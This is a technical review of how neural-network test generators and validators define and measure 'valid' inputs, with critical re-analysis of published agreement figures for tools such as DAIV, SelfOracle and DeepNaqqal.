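According to Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues (2025) in *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving*, the main reason for using synthetic scenes is that they supply rare or dangerous situations at scale. One dataset they describe, Adver-City, uses a driving simulator to recreate hazardous road layouts from real accident reports and adds intense glare and heavy fog.

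The accident reports are good evidence that the situations occur, but they don't show that a camera at the scene would have recorded the pixels the simulator draws. If the network misses a car because the simulated fog has an unnatural texture, the failure is spurious, even though fog, car and road are all in the domain.

A control can help separate failures caused by the simulator from failures caused by the condition it simulates. Suppose a network fails on 0.1% of real photographs taken in clear weather, 5% of simulated scenes in clear weather, and 20% of simulated scenes in snow. The simulator alone seems to cause many failures, so the tester should not report 20% as the effect of snow. Subtracting the 5% would not reliably isolate that effect either, because the simulator may render snow less accurately than clear weather. Testing the network on even a few dozen real photographs of snowy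 scenes would show whether 20% is roughly right for real snow.

The same check works for edited photographs. SmartInside AI could run a picture through its diffusion model without requesting any weather change and see whether the detector's output changes. If it often did, the editing itself would be at least partly responsible for the failures in snow.

### The dispute over pixel noise

Testers disagree about whether failures caused by faint noise, like those DLFuzz finds, matter. Huang and colleagues think most of the alterations that existing tools find are too unnatural to occur in real operation. Their own method searches for pixel changes that look natural.

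A search looks for a pattern that pushes the image in a harmful direction, and a camera is very unlikely to produce such a pattern by chance. Random noise on an MNIST image spreads over 784 directions, so its component along any one of them is typically about 1/√784, or 1/28, of its total size. If only one direction were harmful, random noise would have to be roughly 28 times as strong as the searched pattern to push the image equally far. Many directions may be harmful, which lowers the figure but does not make a chance match likely.

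Real sensors do produce defects. Hawkins mentions noise, dead pixels and camera damage as grounds for rejecting an image before it reaches the network. To cover such faults, a tester should imitate a failing sensor, for example by blacking out the same few pixels in every frame. DeepXplore's imitation of dirt on a lens is closer to this than DLFuzz's noise. If an earlier stage removes the noise or rejects the image, the test has to include that stage, because otherwise the network would be tested on inputs it never receives in the complete system.

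An attacker trying to cause a failure does not choose inputs at their usual frequency, so a pattern that would never occur by chance can arrive every day once someone has found it. Its relevance then depends on whether the attacker can get it into the system. A customer at the bank's counter has only pen and paper, and the scanner would probably blur a pattern of faint single-pixel changes. If the bank also lets customers upload an image file from home, they can set every pixel as they like, and the digit reader has to withstand the same pattern.

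## How testing papers came to use one word for several criteria

In 2017, Pei and colleagues tried to keep DeepXplore's images realistic by allowing only a few kinds of change, such as different lighting or tiny black patches. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) wrote in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* that these constraints were meant to produce test images that are "valid and realistic".

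DeepXplore measures neither operational relevance nor semantic validity. It only restricts how an image can be changed, and the permitted changes include brightening a digit until the picture is nearly white. The changes have some operational relevance, since glare and dirt do affect real cameras. But DeepXplore assumes that at least one network is wrong whenever two disagree, which is true only if the image has a correct answer. That requires semantic validity, which restricting the changes does not guarantee.

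### "Natural" and "plausible" images

Harel-Canada and colleagues use the word "naturalness". They wanted to know whether tests improve when a generator raises neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons that become active on at least one test. They modified two standard attack programs to reward evenly spread activity and built 2,095 sets of 100 images. They wanted natural images because networks have to solve real-world problems and should be tested on realistic inputs.

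They measured naturalness with two scores from research on image generators. The Inception Score is high if a network trained on ImageNet assigns each image to one class with high confidence and the whole set covers many classes. The Fréchet Inception Distance compares only the means and covariances of the features that such a network extracts from the generated images and from the originals.

Only 1 of 64 correlations supported a link between higher coverage and much more natural images, and 44 pointed the other way. This is good evidence that increasing coverage made the images statistically less like the originals. It is weaker evidence about whether people could recognise them, because one unreadable image in a set of 100 barely changes the average features, and Nguyen and colleagues had shown that a network can classify a pattern with high confidence even when it means nothing to a person.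 Harel-Canada and colleagues had to leave out MNIST because both scores suit photographs and not digits.

Kang and colleagues, who introduced Sinvad in 2020, use three criteria in their longer 2024 paper. They want to focus testing on "plausible usage scenarios", which is operational relevance. They call an image realistic if "a reasonable person" could see that it would naturally be part of a certain dataset, which is close to semantic validity. Sinvad itself searches the outputs of an autoencoder trained on the training images, which is a distributional constraint. Kang and colleagues don't assume that these criteria coincide. They point out that the autoencoder was trained on only a small sample of realistic images, and they collected 18,000 ratings from more than 500 people to check the results.

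### Three meanings of V

Dola and colleagues use the letter V for three different things. It first stands for the set of inputs to which the specification S gives a proper output and not the error value e:

V = {x : S(x) ≠ e}.

V then appears in the guarantee that training is supposed to provide,

Pr(f(x) = S(x) | x ∈ V) ≥ 1 − ε,

where f is the network. A set has no probabilities of its own, so this formula is incomplete until someone says how often each valid input occurs. A network that reads hazy digits badly will be less accurate where hazy digits are common, for example, even though the set of valid images is the same.

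Dola and colleagues fill the gap with the training data. They write of "the set of valid inputs comprised of the data distribution", and later use V for the training distribution itself. In their experiments, an input counts as valid if its reconstruction probability r(x), the autoencoder's score, is at least a threshold α. Written out as an argument, the steps are:

1. An input is invalid if the specification gives it the error value.
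2. The specification gives a proper output to exactly those inputs that are likely under the training distribution P.
3. An input is likely under P exactly when r(x) ≥ α.
4. Therefore, an input with r(x) < α is invalid.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but each premise needs support.

Premise 1 needs a specification, and Dola and colleagues acknowledge that networks generally lack a well-defined one. For a digit reader, the obvious candidate is the human labelling function h, with "none" in place of e. V then contains the images in which a person would see a digit, so membership in V is semantic validity. But a bank could write a specification that returns e for any slip filled in with a marker pen, and membership would then depend on operational relevance.

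Premise 2 contains two claims. The first is that every image in V is likely under P. Dismissing a rejected image as invalid relies on this claim, and a 5 on a grey haze is a counterexample. The second is that every image likely under P is in V. Trusting an accepted image relies on this claim, and a scrawl is a counterexample if the training set contains many scrawls. Dola and colleagues support the premise on the grounds that training gives no guarantee outside P, but this doesn't settle what the correct output for a hazy 5 should be.

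Premise 3 needs evidence that the autoencoder correctly separates valid inputs from invalid ones. At the chosen thresholds, it rejected 0.3% of real MNIST digits and accepted 1.4% of the clothing pictures used as invalid examples. For SVHN, it rejected 2.4% of the house numbers and accepted 6.2% of the CIFAR-10 photographs. These error rates are low, but a picture of a shoe is both unlike the training data and not a digit. The experiment included no images that separate the two properties, such as readable digits on an unfamiliar background, so its results can't show that a low score means there is no digit.

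### What the study found

Dola and colleagues tested the generators DeepXplore, DLFuzz and DeepConcolic on four networks trained on MNIST and four trained on SVHN. DeepConcolic alternates between running the network on an image and solving for a new image that would activate a chosen neuron. DeepXplore and DLFuzz started from 500 randomly chosen test images per dataset, while DeepConcolic started from a single image and had 12 hours to run.

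The autoencoder classified 42% of the tests as invalid on average, but the individual figures ranged from under 1% to 100%. When DeepXplore generated images by changing the lighting, the autoencoder rejected 94% of those made for one MNIST network and under 1% of those made for another. The average could easily have been different with other networks or generators.

The figures also changed when Dola and colleagues replaced the autoencoder with PixelCNN++.

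| Generator and dataset | Invalid according to the autoencoder | Invalid according to PixelCNN++ |
|---|---|---|
| DLFuzz, MNIST | 36–46% for three networks, under 1% for the fourth | 100% |
| DLFuzz, SVHN | 9–20% | over 60% |
| DeepXplore with black patches, MNIST | under 1% | 0% |
| DeepConcolic, both datasets | 100% | 100% |

The two detectors disagree about nearly every image that DLFuzz made for the fourth MNIST network. If validity depends on the specification, an image either has a proper output or doesn't, so one detector must be wrong about each of these images. If validity depends on likelihood, the detectors may just use different cutoffs. Dola and colleagues conclude that the generators produce invalid tests under either detector, but that the number of invalid tests depends on the generative model.

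They also compared the coverage of valid and invalid tests, using neuron coverage and three finer measures. The finer measures record how much of each neuron's usual output range the tests reach, or whether the tests push its output outside that range. Across 8 networks, 3 generators and 4 measures, the invalid tests achieved at least as much coverage as the valid ones 72% of the time.

This percentage overstates the result. A third of the 96 comparisons had no valid tests because the autoencoder had rejected everything DeepConcolic made. Valid coverage was therefore zero, and the invalid tests could not do worse. For the other two generators, the published tables show the invalid tests matching or beating the valid ones in 38 of 64 comparisons, or 59%. Nine of those 38 were ties, including five in which both sets scored zero.

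The sets also differed in size, and a larger set usually has higher coverage. When Dola and colleagues compared 100 valid with 100 invalid tests for a small digit classifier, the valid ones had slightly higher neuron coverage for both DLFuzz and DeepXplore. Adding DeepXplore's invalid tests to its valid ones raised coverage from 69.2% to 80.8%, but adding another 100 valid tests might also have raised it.

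### If "invalid" means only "unlike the training data"

Several conclusions still hold under this narrower reading. The three generators produce images that two different detectors classify as unlike the training data, though the detectors give different counts. Coverage doesn't separate familiar images from unfamiliar ones, so a tester who tries to maximise it may collect unfamiliar ones.

Their improved generator also does what it should on this reading. Dola and colleagues added the autoencoder's score to DeepXplore's objective,

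new objective = old objective + λ·r(x),

and kept only the failures that scored at least α. From 200 seeds per dataset, this produced 5.6 times as many accepted tests as the original DeepXplore on MNIST and 1.6 times as many on SVHN. The average time per accepted test fell from 4.7 minutes to 1.7. But the same autoencoder steered the search and judged its results. The experiment therefore shows that the new generator finds more failures on familiar-looking images, and leaves open whether people would recognise more of them.

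Other conclusions require more than showing that an input is unfamiliar. Dola and colleagues say that invalid tests "falsely inflate" coverage and add work with little value. But if a hazy image of a 5 activates neurons that no clean digit activates, the extra coverage isn't false, because the image still has a right answer. The tests would have little value if the images had no right answer or could never occur in use, but a low score doesn't establish either.

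There is still a good practical reason to use an autoencoder instead of asking people. In the experiment with 200 seeds, the original DeepXplore needed about 6,200 validity checks across the eight networks, too many for people to do during a search. An autoencoder is a reasonable substitute if the generator's bad images are both unreadable and unlike the training data, and its good images are neither. In that case, the two criteria accept and reject the same images, even though they mean different things.

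A tester can check this by showing people a random sample of the rejected images. If none of 100 shows a recognisable digit, probably fewer than 3% of all the rejected images do, since a higher share would produce such a sample less than 5% of the time. The sample has to come from the generator in question. If some of the rejected images are readable, what they have in common matters, because losing every hazy digit removes a whole kind of test, while losing 5% of the readable digits at random does little harm.

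### From "relevant" to "semantically meaningful"

Berend, also writing in 2021, makes the link by definition, calling failures on unfamiliar images "not relevant to the DL [deep learning] task", but admits that there is no perfect ground truth for unfamiliarity. The counts also fit poorly with the idea that unfamiliarity explains failures, because the network correctly classified many of the images that Berend's definition makes irrelevant to its task. In MNIST tests guided by neuron coverage, the detector placed 79% of the correctly classified images outside the distribution, but only 13% of the misclassified ones. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 62% and 55%.

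Riccio and Tonella defined validity by whether people could recognize the input, and treated the autoencoders as attempts to predict this. Later papers adopted their human surveys but often kept the distributional definition as well.

*Enhancing Valid Test Input Generation with Distribution Awareness for Deep Neural Networks* (Zhang, Keung and colleagues, 2024) defined invalid inputs as those "out of the learned distribution". It then used people's answers as the ground truth for judging four automated validators. For MNIST, people chose a digit from 0 to 9, "Not a handwritten digit", or a digit outside the ten classes, such as 11, which measures semantic validity. For driving photographs from the company Udacity, people said whether a camera was likely to capture the image in real driving, which measures operational relevance. The instructions explained "likely" with examples such as seeing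 the road clearly and being able to steer confidently. Those examples could lead people to reject images of thick fog, which occurs on real roads but keeps drivers from seeing clearly.

The results for both questions appear under the single heading "Human". Neither question tests the stated definition, because someone looking at a digit can't tell how common similar images were among 60,000 training examples. If a validator rejects a digit that people accept, it may have misjudged the distribution, or it may be right about the distribution and the two criteria differ.

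Ghobari and colleagues combine several criteria for validity in the introduction to their 2025 paper on HiL-TV. They say valid inputs "fall within the expected distribution" and satisfy constraints that the training data define. They treat Riccio and Tonella's human definition as a special case of this definition, although a hazy image of a 5 can meet the human definition and still lie outside the distribution. They then warn that invalid inputs cause errors that would never occur within the system's "operational boundaries".

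Their experiments mainly measure label preservation, which means whether a cracked insulator still looks cracked after the edit, or whether people still give the same answer. This suits the company, which needs to know whether the old label still applies. But HiL-TV's 97% accuracy is not evidence that it can determine whether an image falls within any distribution.

The 2025 survey by Guo and colleagues says that valid inputs must be "semantically meaningful", for example visually recognisable to people. Among the studies it covers, 18 checked validity automatically and 18 by hand, including 10 that did both. The automatic measures include the size of the change from the seed, the Inception Score and the Fréchet Inception Distance, none of which involves asking a person what an image shows. The survey also describes generators that discard any image too far from its seed, and says that this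 limit ensures the image stays "semantically consistent". A distance limit can't ensure that, because changing 20 pixels was enough to turn the 3 into a 5.

In their survey, Guo and colleagues describe Dola and colleagues' improved generator as producing "semantically valid yet error-inducing inputs". The 2021 experiments showed only that the images scored above the autoencoder's threshold. A reader who relies on the survey would reasonably assume that people had recognised the images.

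### Generators from 2026

In some of the newest studies, such as those of HyNeA and latent regularisation, people judged whether a generated image still belonged to the expected class. This measured label preservation directly instead of inferring it from a density.

Duan and colleagues, whose co-author Matthew Dwyer also worked on the 2021 paper, compare a test with its seed instead of with the training distribution. They argue that a test should stay semantically close to its seed, because otherwise a failure may come from a change of meaning and not from a weakness in the network. This is a concern about label preservation. They call the feature distance between the two images "semantic drift" and accurately describe it as a measure of how close an image is to its seed. Elsewhere they write that moving too far from the "data manifold", roughly the region that realistic images occupy, compromises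 "semantic validity", which ties an image's meaning to how typical it is, as in the 2021 paper.

Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner (2026), in *FuzzInsight*, justify their tests by operational relevance. They apply "realistic perturbations from the operational domain", such as fog, rain and motion blur, and drop the usual strict limits on pixel change because real weather can exceed them. This argument suits one of their four datasets, a collection of German traffic signs, better than it suits MNIST, because handwritten digits are rarely exposed to such weather. The limits were also a rough safeguard against changing an image so much that its seed's label no longer applied. Their program flags as a "corner case" every altered image that the network misclassifies, even if fog hides the sign completely.

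They describe corner cases as rare inputs from low-probability regions. One of their search criteria rewards an altered image for having a higher value of

−log p̂(x),

where p̂(x) is the estimated density of the training data around x, measured in the network's internal features. Dola and colleagues treat low density as a reason to discard an image, while here it is a reason to keep one.

Vekariya and colleagues also retrained their networks on the corner cases. Accuracy on generated images held back from the retraining rose by an average of 77.5 percentage points, while accuracy on the original test images fell by 0.4 points. This suggests that most of the altered images still contain enough information to predict the seed's label, if the held-back images came from different seeds than the retraining images. If they came from the same seeds, a network could do well by recognising the seed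 image.

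## How often the criteria disagree on the same inputs

Riccio and Tonella gave the same generated images to people and to the automated validators DAIV and SelfOracle. Four of these images show how a picture can meet one criterion and fail another.

| Image | Automated validators | People |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digit with faint noise on its black background | DAIV rejects it, SelfOracle accepts it | Recognise a digit |
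| House number that DeepJanus redrew in black and white | Both reject it | Recognise a house number |
| Patchwork of textures that Sinvad made for ImageNet | Both accept it | See no real object |
| House number that Sinvad altered from a 5 | Both accept it | Recognise a digit, but read it as a 1 |

Both validators measure how familiar a picture is, so they can reject a readable digit and accept a meaningless patchwork. Neither uses the seed, so neither can detect that a 5 has become a 1.

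The most common of these problems was a lost label. The two viewers agreed about the validity of 914 of the 1,080 images and judged 819 of them valid, but about 280 of those 819 no longer showed the seed's class. DAIV's result differed from the viewers' on 271 of the 914 images, and SelfOracle's differed on 173.

### The 78% agreement

For each generator and dataset, Riccio and Tonella calculated how often a validator gave the same verdict as the viewers. The average was 78%, which they describe as a good match. *XMutant* (2025), which presents a generator guided by explanations of a network's decisions, cites this high agreement as a reason for checking its images with SelfOracle, although people also judged them.

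The 78% agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because the viewers judged most of the images valid. A program that accepted every image would agree with them on 819 of the 914, or 90%. Its agreement would be 88% if averaged over generators and datasets, as the paper does. Riccio and Tonella publish the counts but don't make this comparison. The totals and balanced accuracies below are new calculations from those counts.

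Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of valid images that a validator accepts and the share of invalid images that it rejects. A validator that accepts everything scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second, so its balanced accuracy is 50%. Tossing a coin for each image also scores 50% on average.

| | Accept everything | DAIV | SelfOracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid images accepted, out of 819 | 819 | 603 | 712 |
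| Invalid images rejected, out of 95 | 0 | 40 | 29 |
| Agreement with people | 90% | 70% | 81% |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 58% | 59% |

Filtering with SelfOracle would discard 107 valid images and reduce the share of invalid images in the test set only from 10.4% to 8.5%. Filtering with DAIV would discard 216 valid images and reduce the share to 8.4%.

Even these small gains come mostly from one generator. All 29 invalid images that SelfOracle rejected were house numbers redrawn by DeepJanus. SelfOracle rejected 75 of the 76 images in that group, including all 46 that people could read, and the one it accepted was unreadable. It evidently rejected the images because of their black-and-white style, so its rejections of the unreadable ones were correct only by coincidence.

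DAIV rejected all 76 of these pictures, which accounts for 30 of its 40 correct rejections. The other 10 were house numbers from DeepXplore. DAIV rejected 63% of the invalid images in the DeepXplore group (10 of 16) and 60% of the valid ones (31 of 52), so it barely distinguished between them. Without the DeepJanus house numbers, balanced accuracy falls to 47% for DAIV and 46% for SelfOracle, slightly below the 50% expected from random guessing.

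The validators' verdicts on DeepXplore's MNIST digits mostly contradicted human judgments. Both validators accepted all 18 images that people found unreadable. Of the 75 readable images, DAIV rejected 65 and SelfOracle rejected 60. An autoencoder trained on images with black backgrounds should easily reconstruct DeepXplore's nearly black images, which may explain some of the wrong acceptances.

The counts show that, for these five generators, unfamiliarity was a poor guide to whether people could recognise an image. The validators may still be good at detecting unfamiliar images, which is what their designers built them to do. A black-and-white house number, for example, is unlike the SVHN photographs.

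### How well people agree with each other

The 914 images do not include another 166 on which the two viewers disagreed, 134 of them from SVHN. In practice, a validator has to classify such images too.

The two viewers agreed on whether an image was valid for 84.6% of the 1,080 images. Always answering "valid" would have matched a randomly chosen viewer 83.5% of the time, so by raw agreement a second viewer does hardly better. The difference is larger in balanced accuracy. If one viewer's answers are taken as the truth, the other viewer scores 72%, while always answering "valid" scores 50%.

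### Conflicting verdicts on DLFuzz's digits

DLFuzz adds faint noise to images of digits from MNIST. Dola and colleagues (2021), Riccio and Tonella (2022), and Zhang and colleagues (2024) each checked whether the resulting images were valid. The table gives the percentage that each judge considered invalid.

| Judge | 2021 study | 2022 study | 2024 study |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAIV's autoencoder | 36–46% for three networks, under 1% for a fourth | 60–63% | 74% |
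| PixelCNN++ | 100% | not used | 100% |
| SelfOracle | not used | 0–15% | not used |
| People | not asked | 0% | 8% |

The 2022 column gives ranges for DAIV and SelfOracle because the paper's tables conflict. In one table, SelfOracle accepted 85 of the 100 images, but in the detailed comparison with human viewers, it accepted all 99 on which the viewers agreed. Using the lower figure would reduce SelfOracle's overall balanced accuracy by about one percentage point.

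Dola and colleagues started from 500 random test digits and tested four networks, while Riccio and Tonella used only 5s and tested one network. The autoencoder's 36–46% in the first study and the viewers' 0% in the second therefore come from different images as well as different judges.

Zhang and colleagues remove most of this doubt by having people and validators judge the same 100 images. PixelCNN++ rejected all 100, DAIV rejected 74, and people rejected 8. When two people disagreed, a third decided, so the researchers did not have to discard any images.

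The way PixelCNN++ calculates density suggests why it is so strict. It predicts each pixel value x_i from the pixels before it and adds up the results:

log p(x) = Σ_i log p(x_i | x_1, …, x_{i−1}).

MNIST backgrounds are black, so the model can predict their pixels with near certainty, and faint noise makes each one slightly less probable. If the noise halved the probability of each of 500 background pixels, the probability of the whole picture would fall by a factor of 2^500, or about 10^150, even though a person would still see the same digit.

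Such noise may well be almost absent from MNIST, which would make the PixelCNN++ verdict correct. If so, most of these digits are distributionally invalid but semantically valid, and a better density model would not make the two criteria agree. PixelCNN++ and DAIV are both supposed to measure familiarity, so the gap between them needs another explanation, such as different cutoffs.

### Four validators on digits and driving photographs

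Zhang and colleagues also tested two validators that use features a network extracts from an image. DeepSVDD trains a network to map training images to features close to a central point, and rejects an image whose features fall outside a sphere around that point. DeepKNN rejects an image if its features are too far from those of its k-th nearest neighbour in the training set, with k = 50 for MNIST and 100 for the driving photographs.

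Each dataset had 500 generated images: 100 from each of DeepXplore's three kinds of alteration, 100 from DLFuzz and 100 from Sinvad. People judged the semantic validity of the MNIST images and the operational relevance of the driving photographs, as far as ordinary people can judge it.

The paper reports average agreement of 49% to 77%. In the next table, the balanced accuracies and the row for accepting everything are calculated from the paper's counts.

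| Validator | MNIST agreement | MNIST balanced accuracy | Driving agreement | Driving balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 84% | 50% | 75% | 50% |
| DAIV | 51% | 35% | 60% | 40% |
| DeepSVDD | 69% | 45% | 77% | 55% |
| DeepKNN | 72% | 62% | 72% | 53% |
| PixelCNN++ | 49% | 55% | 62% | 61% |

On MNIST, all four validators agreed with people less often than a program that accepts every input. On the driving images, only DeepSVDD did better than that program, by two points. The ranking also depends on the measure. Zhang and colleagues recommend DeepSVDD for driving because it had the highest agreement, but PixelCNN++ had the highest balanced accuracy.

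Switching to PixelCNN++ for that reason would be a mistake, because its results also depended heavily on the generator. It rejected 75 of Sinvad's 100 driving images, all of which people considered invalid, and all 100 of DLFuzz's, which people considered valid.

DAIV accepted all of Sinvad's driving images, although they were extremely blurred and people rejected every one. Sinvad generates images with the decoder of an autoencoder, and DAIV checks whether another autoencoder can rebuild them. Autoencoders tend to lose fine detail, so blurred images are probably easy to rebuild. A validator may therefore miss flaws that come from a generator of the same type.

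Zhang and colleagues then added a validator's score to the searches of DeepXplore and DLFuzz, and kept only failures that the validator accepted. The method needs a gradient-based search, so it does not extend to Sinvad. On the driving images, human acceptance rose from 75% to 85% for DeepXplore's lighting changes, and was already 100% for its other two alterations and for DLFuzz. On MNIST, acceptance rose by at most three percentage points for DLFuzz or any of DeepXplore's alterations, too little to rule out chance with about 100 images in each group.

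Merabishvili and colleagues' filter, which checks similarity and the classifier's confidence, also passed many images that people rejected. Across all eight generator settings, people accepted 193 of 200 images that passed the filter on FashionMNIST, but only 124 of 200 on MNIST and 119 of 200 on CIFAR-10. People did not see the images the filter rejected, so these figures do not show how many of those they would have accepted.

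### DeepNaqqal, a validator trained on human answers

If familiarity is a poor substitute for human judgement, a tester can train a validator on human judgements instead. Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2026) did this in *DEEPNAQQAL*, using the answers from Riccio and Tonella's survey. They enlarged the ImageNet part from 80 images to 480 and recruited 96 more people to judge it. As before, they dropped the images on which two viewers disagreed.

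Their tool, DeepNaqqal, starts from VGG16, an image classifier already trained on ImageNet. They keep most of the network fixed and replace its last part with one that outputs "valid" or "invalid". They train on 70% of the images and test on the other 30%, with the same proportions of valid images and of images from each generator in both sets.

Because so few images are invalid, DeepNaqqal makes extra training examples by slightly cropping, rotating or recolouring existing ones. It keeps an extra example only if the classifier under test gets it wrong, so that the training set still consists of reported failures.

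Maryam and colleagues compared DeepNaqqal with six other validators, averaging over seven runs. Three of the six (LLaVA, GPT-4o and GPT-5.1) are language models that accept images. The table shows the validators' agreement with people. The last row is not in the paper, and its MNIST and SVHN figures follow from the 2022 counts.

| Validator | MNIST | SVHN | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepNaqqal | 98.0% | 85.9% | 96.1% |
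| DAIV | 67.7% | 70.1% | 94.7% |
| SelfOracle | 83.4% | 75.9% | 93.9% |
| DeepSVDD | 82.6% | 79.2% | 68.4% |
| LLaVA | 66.7% | 61.0% | 86.7% |
| GPT-4o | 77.7% | 68.2% | 89.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 78.2% | 75.2% | 92.2% |
| Accept everything | about 96% | about 81% | about 95% |

The 95% for ImageNet is an inference. DAIV accepted every ImageNet image in the 2022 study, and if it did so again, its agreement rate equals the share of images that are valid. The scores for individual generators are consistent with this assumption and imply that about 22 of the 441 images were invalid, about 20 of them from Sinvad.

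DeepNaqqal was the only one of the seven validators that clearly beat accepting every input on any dataset. It did so on all three, though by much less than its lead over the others suggests. On MNIST, the paper emphasises a gain of about 14 points over SelfOracle, but the gain over accepting every input is about 2 points.

A validator can beat the accept-everything program only by rejecting invalid images, and each valid image it wrongly rejects offsets one correct rejection. About 4% of the MNIST images are invalid, so DeepNaqqal's 2-point lead means that it rejected at least half of them. On SVHN, its lead is 5 points and 19% of the images are invalid, so it rejected at least a quarter of them. Its balanced accuracy is therefore at least 75% on MNIST and 63% on SVHN.

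On ImageNet, class imbalance explains most of the high scores. A test set of about 130 images would contain about seven invalid ones, so even a validator that accepted every image would score about 95%. DeepNaqqal's lead of 1.4 points over DAIV amounts to about two images, which is too few to show that DeepNaqqal can recognise meaningless photographs in general.

Imbalance also affects the claim that DeepNaqqal needs little training data. With only a tenth of the training set, its agreement fell by 1.4 points on MNIST, 3.3 on SVHN and 2.8 on ImageNet. On MNIST, a tenth of the training set is about 33 images, of which one or two would be invalid. The resulting score of about 97% is close to the 96% achievable without any training, so the small drop is weak evidence of how much the tool had learned.

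The classes in Ghobari and colleagues' data are less lopsided. Accepting every pair of images would score 54% on their power-line data and 81% on CIFAR-10, so HiL-TV's average of 97% is much stronger evidence that it can tell valid pairs from invalid ones. They also tested an autoencoder, using the threshold on reconstruction error that best matched human labels. Even without its repeated requests for labels, HiL-TV averaged 15% higher accuracy than this autoencoder. A badly chosen threshold is therefore unlikely to be the only reason that reconstruction error matches human judgement poorly.

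### Language models as validators

Maryam and colleagues gave each language model a description of validity for the dataset and asked for a yes-or-no answer on one image at a time. They included no labelled examples because, in early trials, the models had repeated the examples' labels regardless of what the new image showed.

Language models agreed with people more often on some generators' images than on others, even though these models can recognize digits and pizzas without learning a particular training distribution. GPT-5.1 agreed with people on 79 of DeepXplore's 93 MNIST digits, compared with 10 for DAIV and 15 for SelfOracle. People accepted all 99 of DLFuzz's MNIST digits, while GPT-5.1 accepted only 26, GPT-4o 46 and LLaVA 95. But LLaVA agreed with people on only 30 of the 94 digits from Feature Perturbations, nearly all of which were valid.

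Maryam and colleagues suggest that datasets like MNIST and SVHN are rare in the models' training data. The wording of the question may also matter, because the models judged whether an image was a plausible instance of its domain, while people chose a class from a list. Someone can pick "5" for a noisy digit and still doubt that it is plausible handwriting. An experiment could separate these explanations by giving the models the survey's question and answer options.

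GPT-4o agreed with people on 42 of Sinvad's 88 ImageNet pictures. If people accepted about 68 of the pictures, as DAIV's score suggests, GPT-4o must have rejected at least 26 of those. It may not have been wrong each time, because the survey's answer options may have prompted people to see a pizza.

OpenAI has released stronger models since GPT-5.1, so these scores are a poor guide to how well a current model would do. But they show that a tester should compare a language model's judgements with people's on the images in question before relying on it. *XMutant* uses ChatGPT to check whether altered film reviews are still valid, on the grounds that human judgements of text are subjective and can be inconsistent. However, a model can be consistent and still wrong, as GPT-5.1 was about most of DLFuzz's digits.

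### Does DeepNaqqal learn validity or the habits of generators?

A validator trained on a generator's output could learn that generator's typical defects instead of what makes an image recognisable. To check this, Maryam and colleagues trained DeepNaqqal on all but one of the generators and tested it on the remaining one. Average agreement was 96.0% on MNIST, 81.9% on SVHN and 92.9% on ImageNet. Accepting every image would have scored 95.9%, 80.9% and probably 93.9% (the figure for DAIV). On average, DeepNaqqal was hardly any better than accepting everything on images from a new generator.

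The results behind these averages differ widely between generators. The next table compares them with those from a separate experiment, in which the researchers trained DeepNaqqal on 70% of one generator's images and tested it on the rest. The table includes every generator with more than one invalid image in the training and test data, except DeepXplore on ImageNet, where nearly all the images were valid.

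| Images tested | Accept everything | Trained on other generators | Trained on the same generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, DeepXplore | 81% | 84% | 98% |
| SVHN, DeepJanus | 61% | 74% | 94% |
| SVHN, DeepXplore | 76% | 87% | 91% |
| SVHN, Feature Perturbations | 81% | 82% | 80% |
| SVHN, Sinvad | 91% | 83% | 92% |
| SVHN, DLFuzz | 96% | 85% | 93% |
| ImageNet, Sinvad | about 77% | 77% | 86% |

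The gap between the last two columns suggests that much of what DeepNaqqal learns is specific to a generator. For DeepJanus's house numbers, training on all the images from the other four generators gave 74%, while training on 70% of DeepJanus's own images gave 94%. The second training set was much smaller, so more data can't explain the difference.

But DeepNaqqal can't simply be recognising which generator made an image. DeepJanus made both readable and unreadable house numbers, so a validator that gave them all the same label would score at most 61%. Some of what DeepNaqqal learned also carries over to generators it hadn't seen, since it scored 13 points higher on DeepJanus and 10 points higher on DeepXplore than it would have by accepting every image. On DLFuzz and Sinvad, it rejected too many images that people could read and scored 11 and 8 points lower than accepting every image would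 have.

The MNIST and ImageNet tests are harder to interpret because, in each, nearly all the invalid images came from one generator. DeepXplore made 18 of the 19 invalid MNIST images, so without it DeepNaqqal had only one invalid digit to learn from, plus altered copies of it. Without Sinvad, the ImageNet data had about two invalid images. Almost any learning method would struggle with so few examples, so the weak results do not show that human judgements of validity can't carry over to a new generator.

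The tests also cover few classes. All the MNIST and SVHN images started as 5s, and all the ImageNet ones were supposed to show a pizza. These results don't show whether DeepNaqqal would reject a ruined 2 or a meaningless picture of a dog. To find out, researchers would need many invalid images from each of several generators, in many classes, and would have to hold out classes as well as generators.

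## Which criteria each purpose of testing requires

Familiarity and human judgement often conflict, but few purposes require both, so a tester doesn't always have to reconcile them. To find out which criteria a purpose requires, the tester can write down the conclusion they want to draw from a failure, then drop one criterion at a time. If the conclusion still follows without it, the purpose doesn't require that criterion.

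A test of the network's answer needs a correct expected answer. Label preservation lets testers use the seed's label, but it isn't necessary if people label the generated image afresh. A 5 that has become a 6 is then a good test with the label 6.

| Purpose | Distributional validity | Semantic validity | Label preservation | Operational relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate accuracy in use | Not needed: inputs should match use, which may differ from training | Needed to count wrong classes; unreadable inputs need a separate count | Needed unless people relabel, because wrong labels distort the rate | Needed, with realistic frequencies, because common inputs affect the rate most |
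| Find faults to repair | Not needed: unfamiliar inputs can show what the training data lacked | Needed: retraining requires a right answer | Needed unless people relabel, because a wrong label teaches a mistake | Needed to decide which faults are worth repairing |
| Check robustness to stated changes | Not needed: the training data may lack the stated change | Needed: an unreadable image cannot keep its label | Needed: the claim is that the right answer stays the same | Needed only if the claim is about conditions of use |
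| Test against an attacker | Not needed: attackers can choose unfamiliar inputs | Depends on the attack: a meaningless image can also do harm | Needed, unless people relabel, if the attack aims at a wrong class | Needed in one respect: the attacker must be able to deliver the input |
| Test the monitor that should reject unfamiliar inputs | Include inputs that fail, to test rejection, and inputs that pass, to count false alarms | Include unreadable inputs, which it should reject, and readable ones | Needed, unless people relabel, to tell whether a rejected answer was wrong | Include inputs from outside the design domain, because they may still arrive |
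| Support a safety argument | Not needed: rare inputs may be the most dangerous | Needed to test answers; unreadable inputs test whether the system abstains | Needed unless people relabel, because label errors can swamp a small failure rate | Needed, with frequencies and the severity of each failure |

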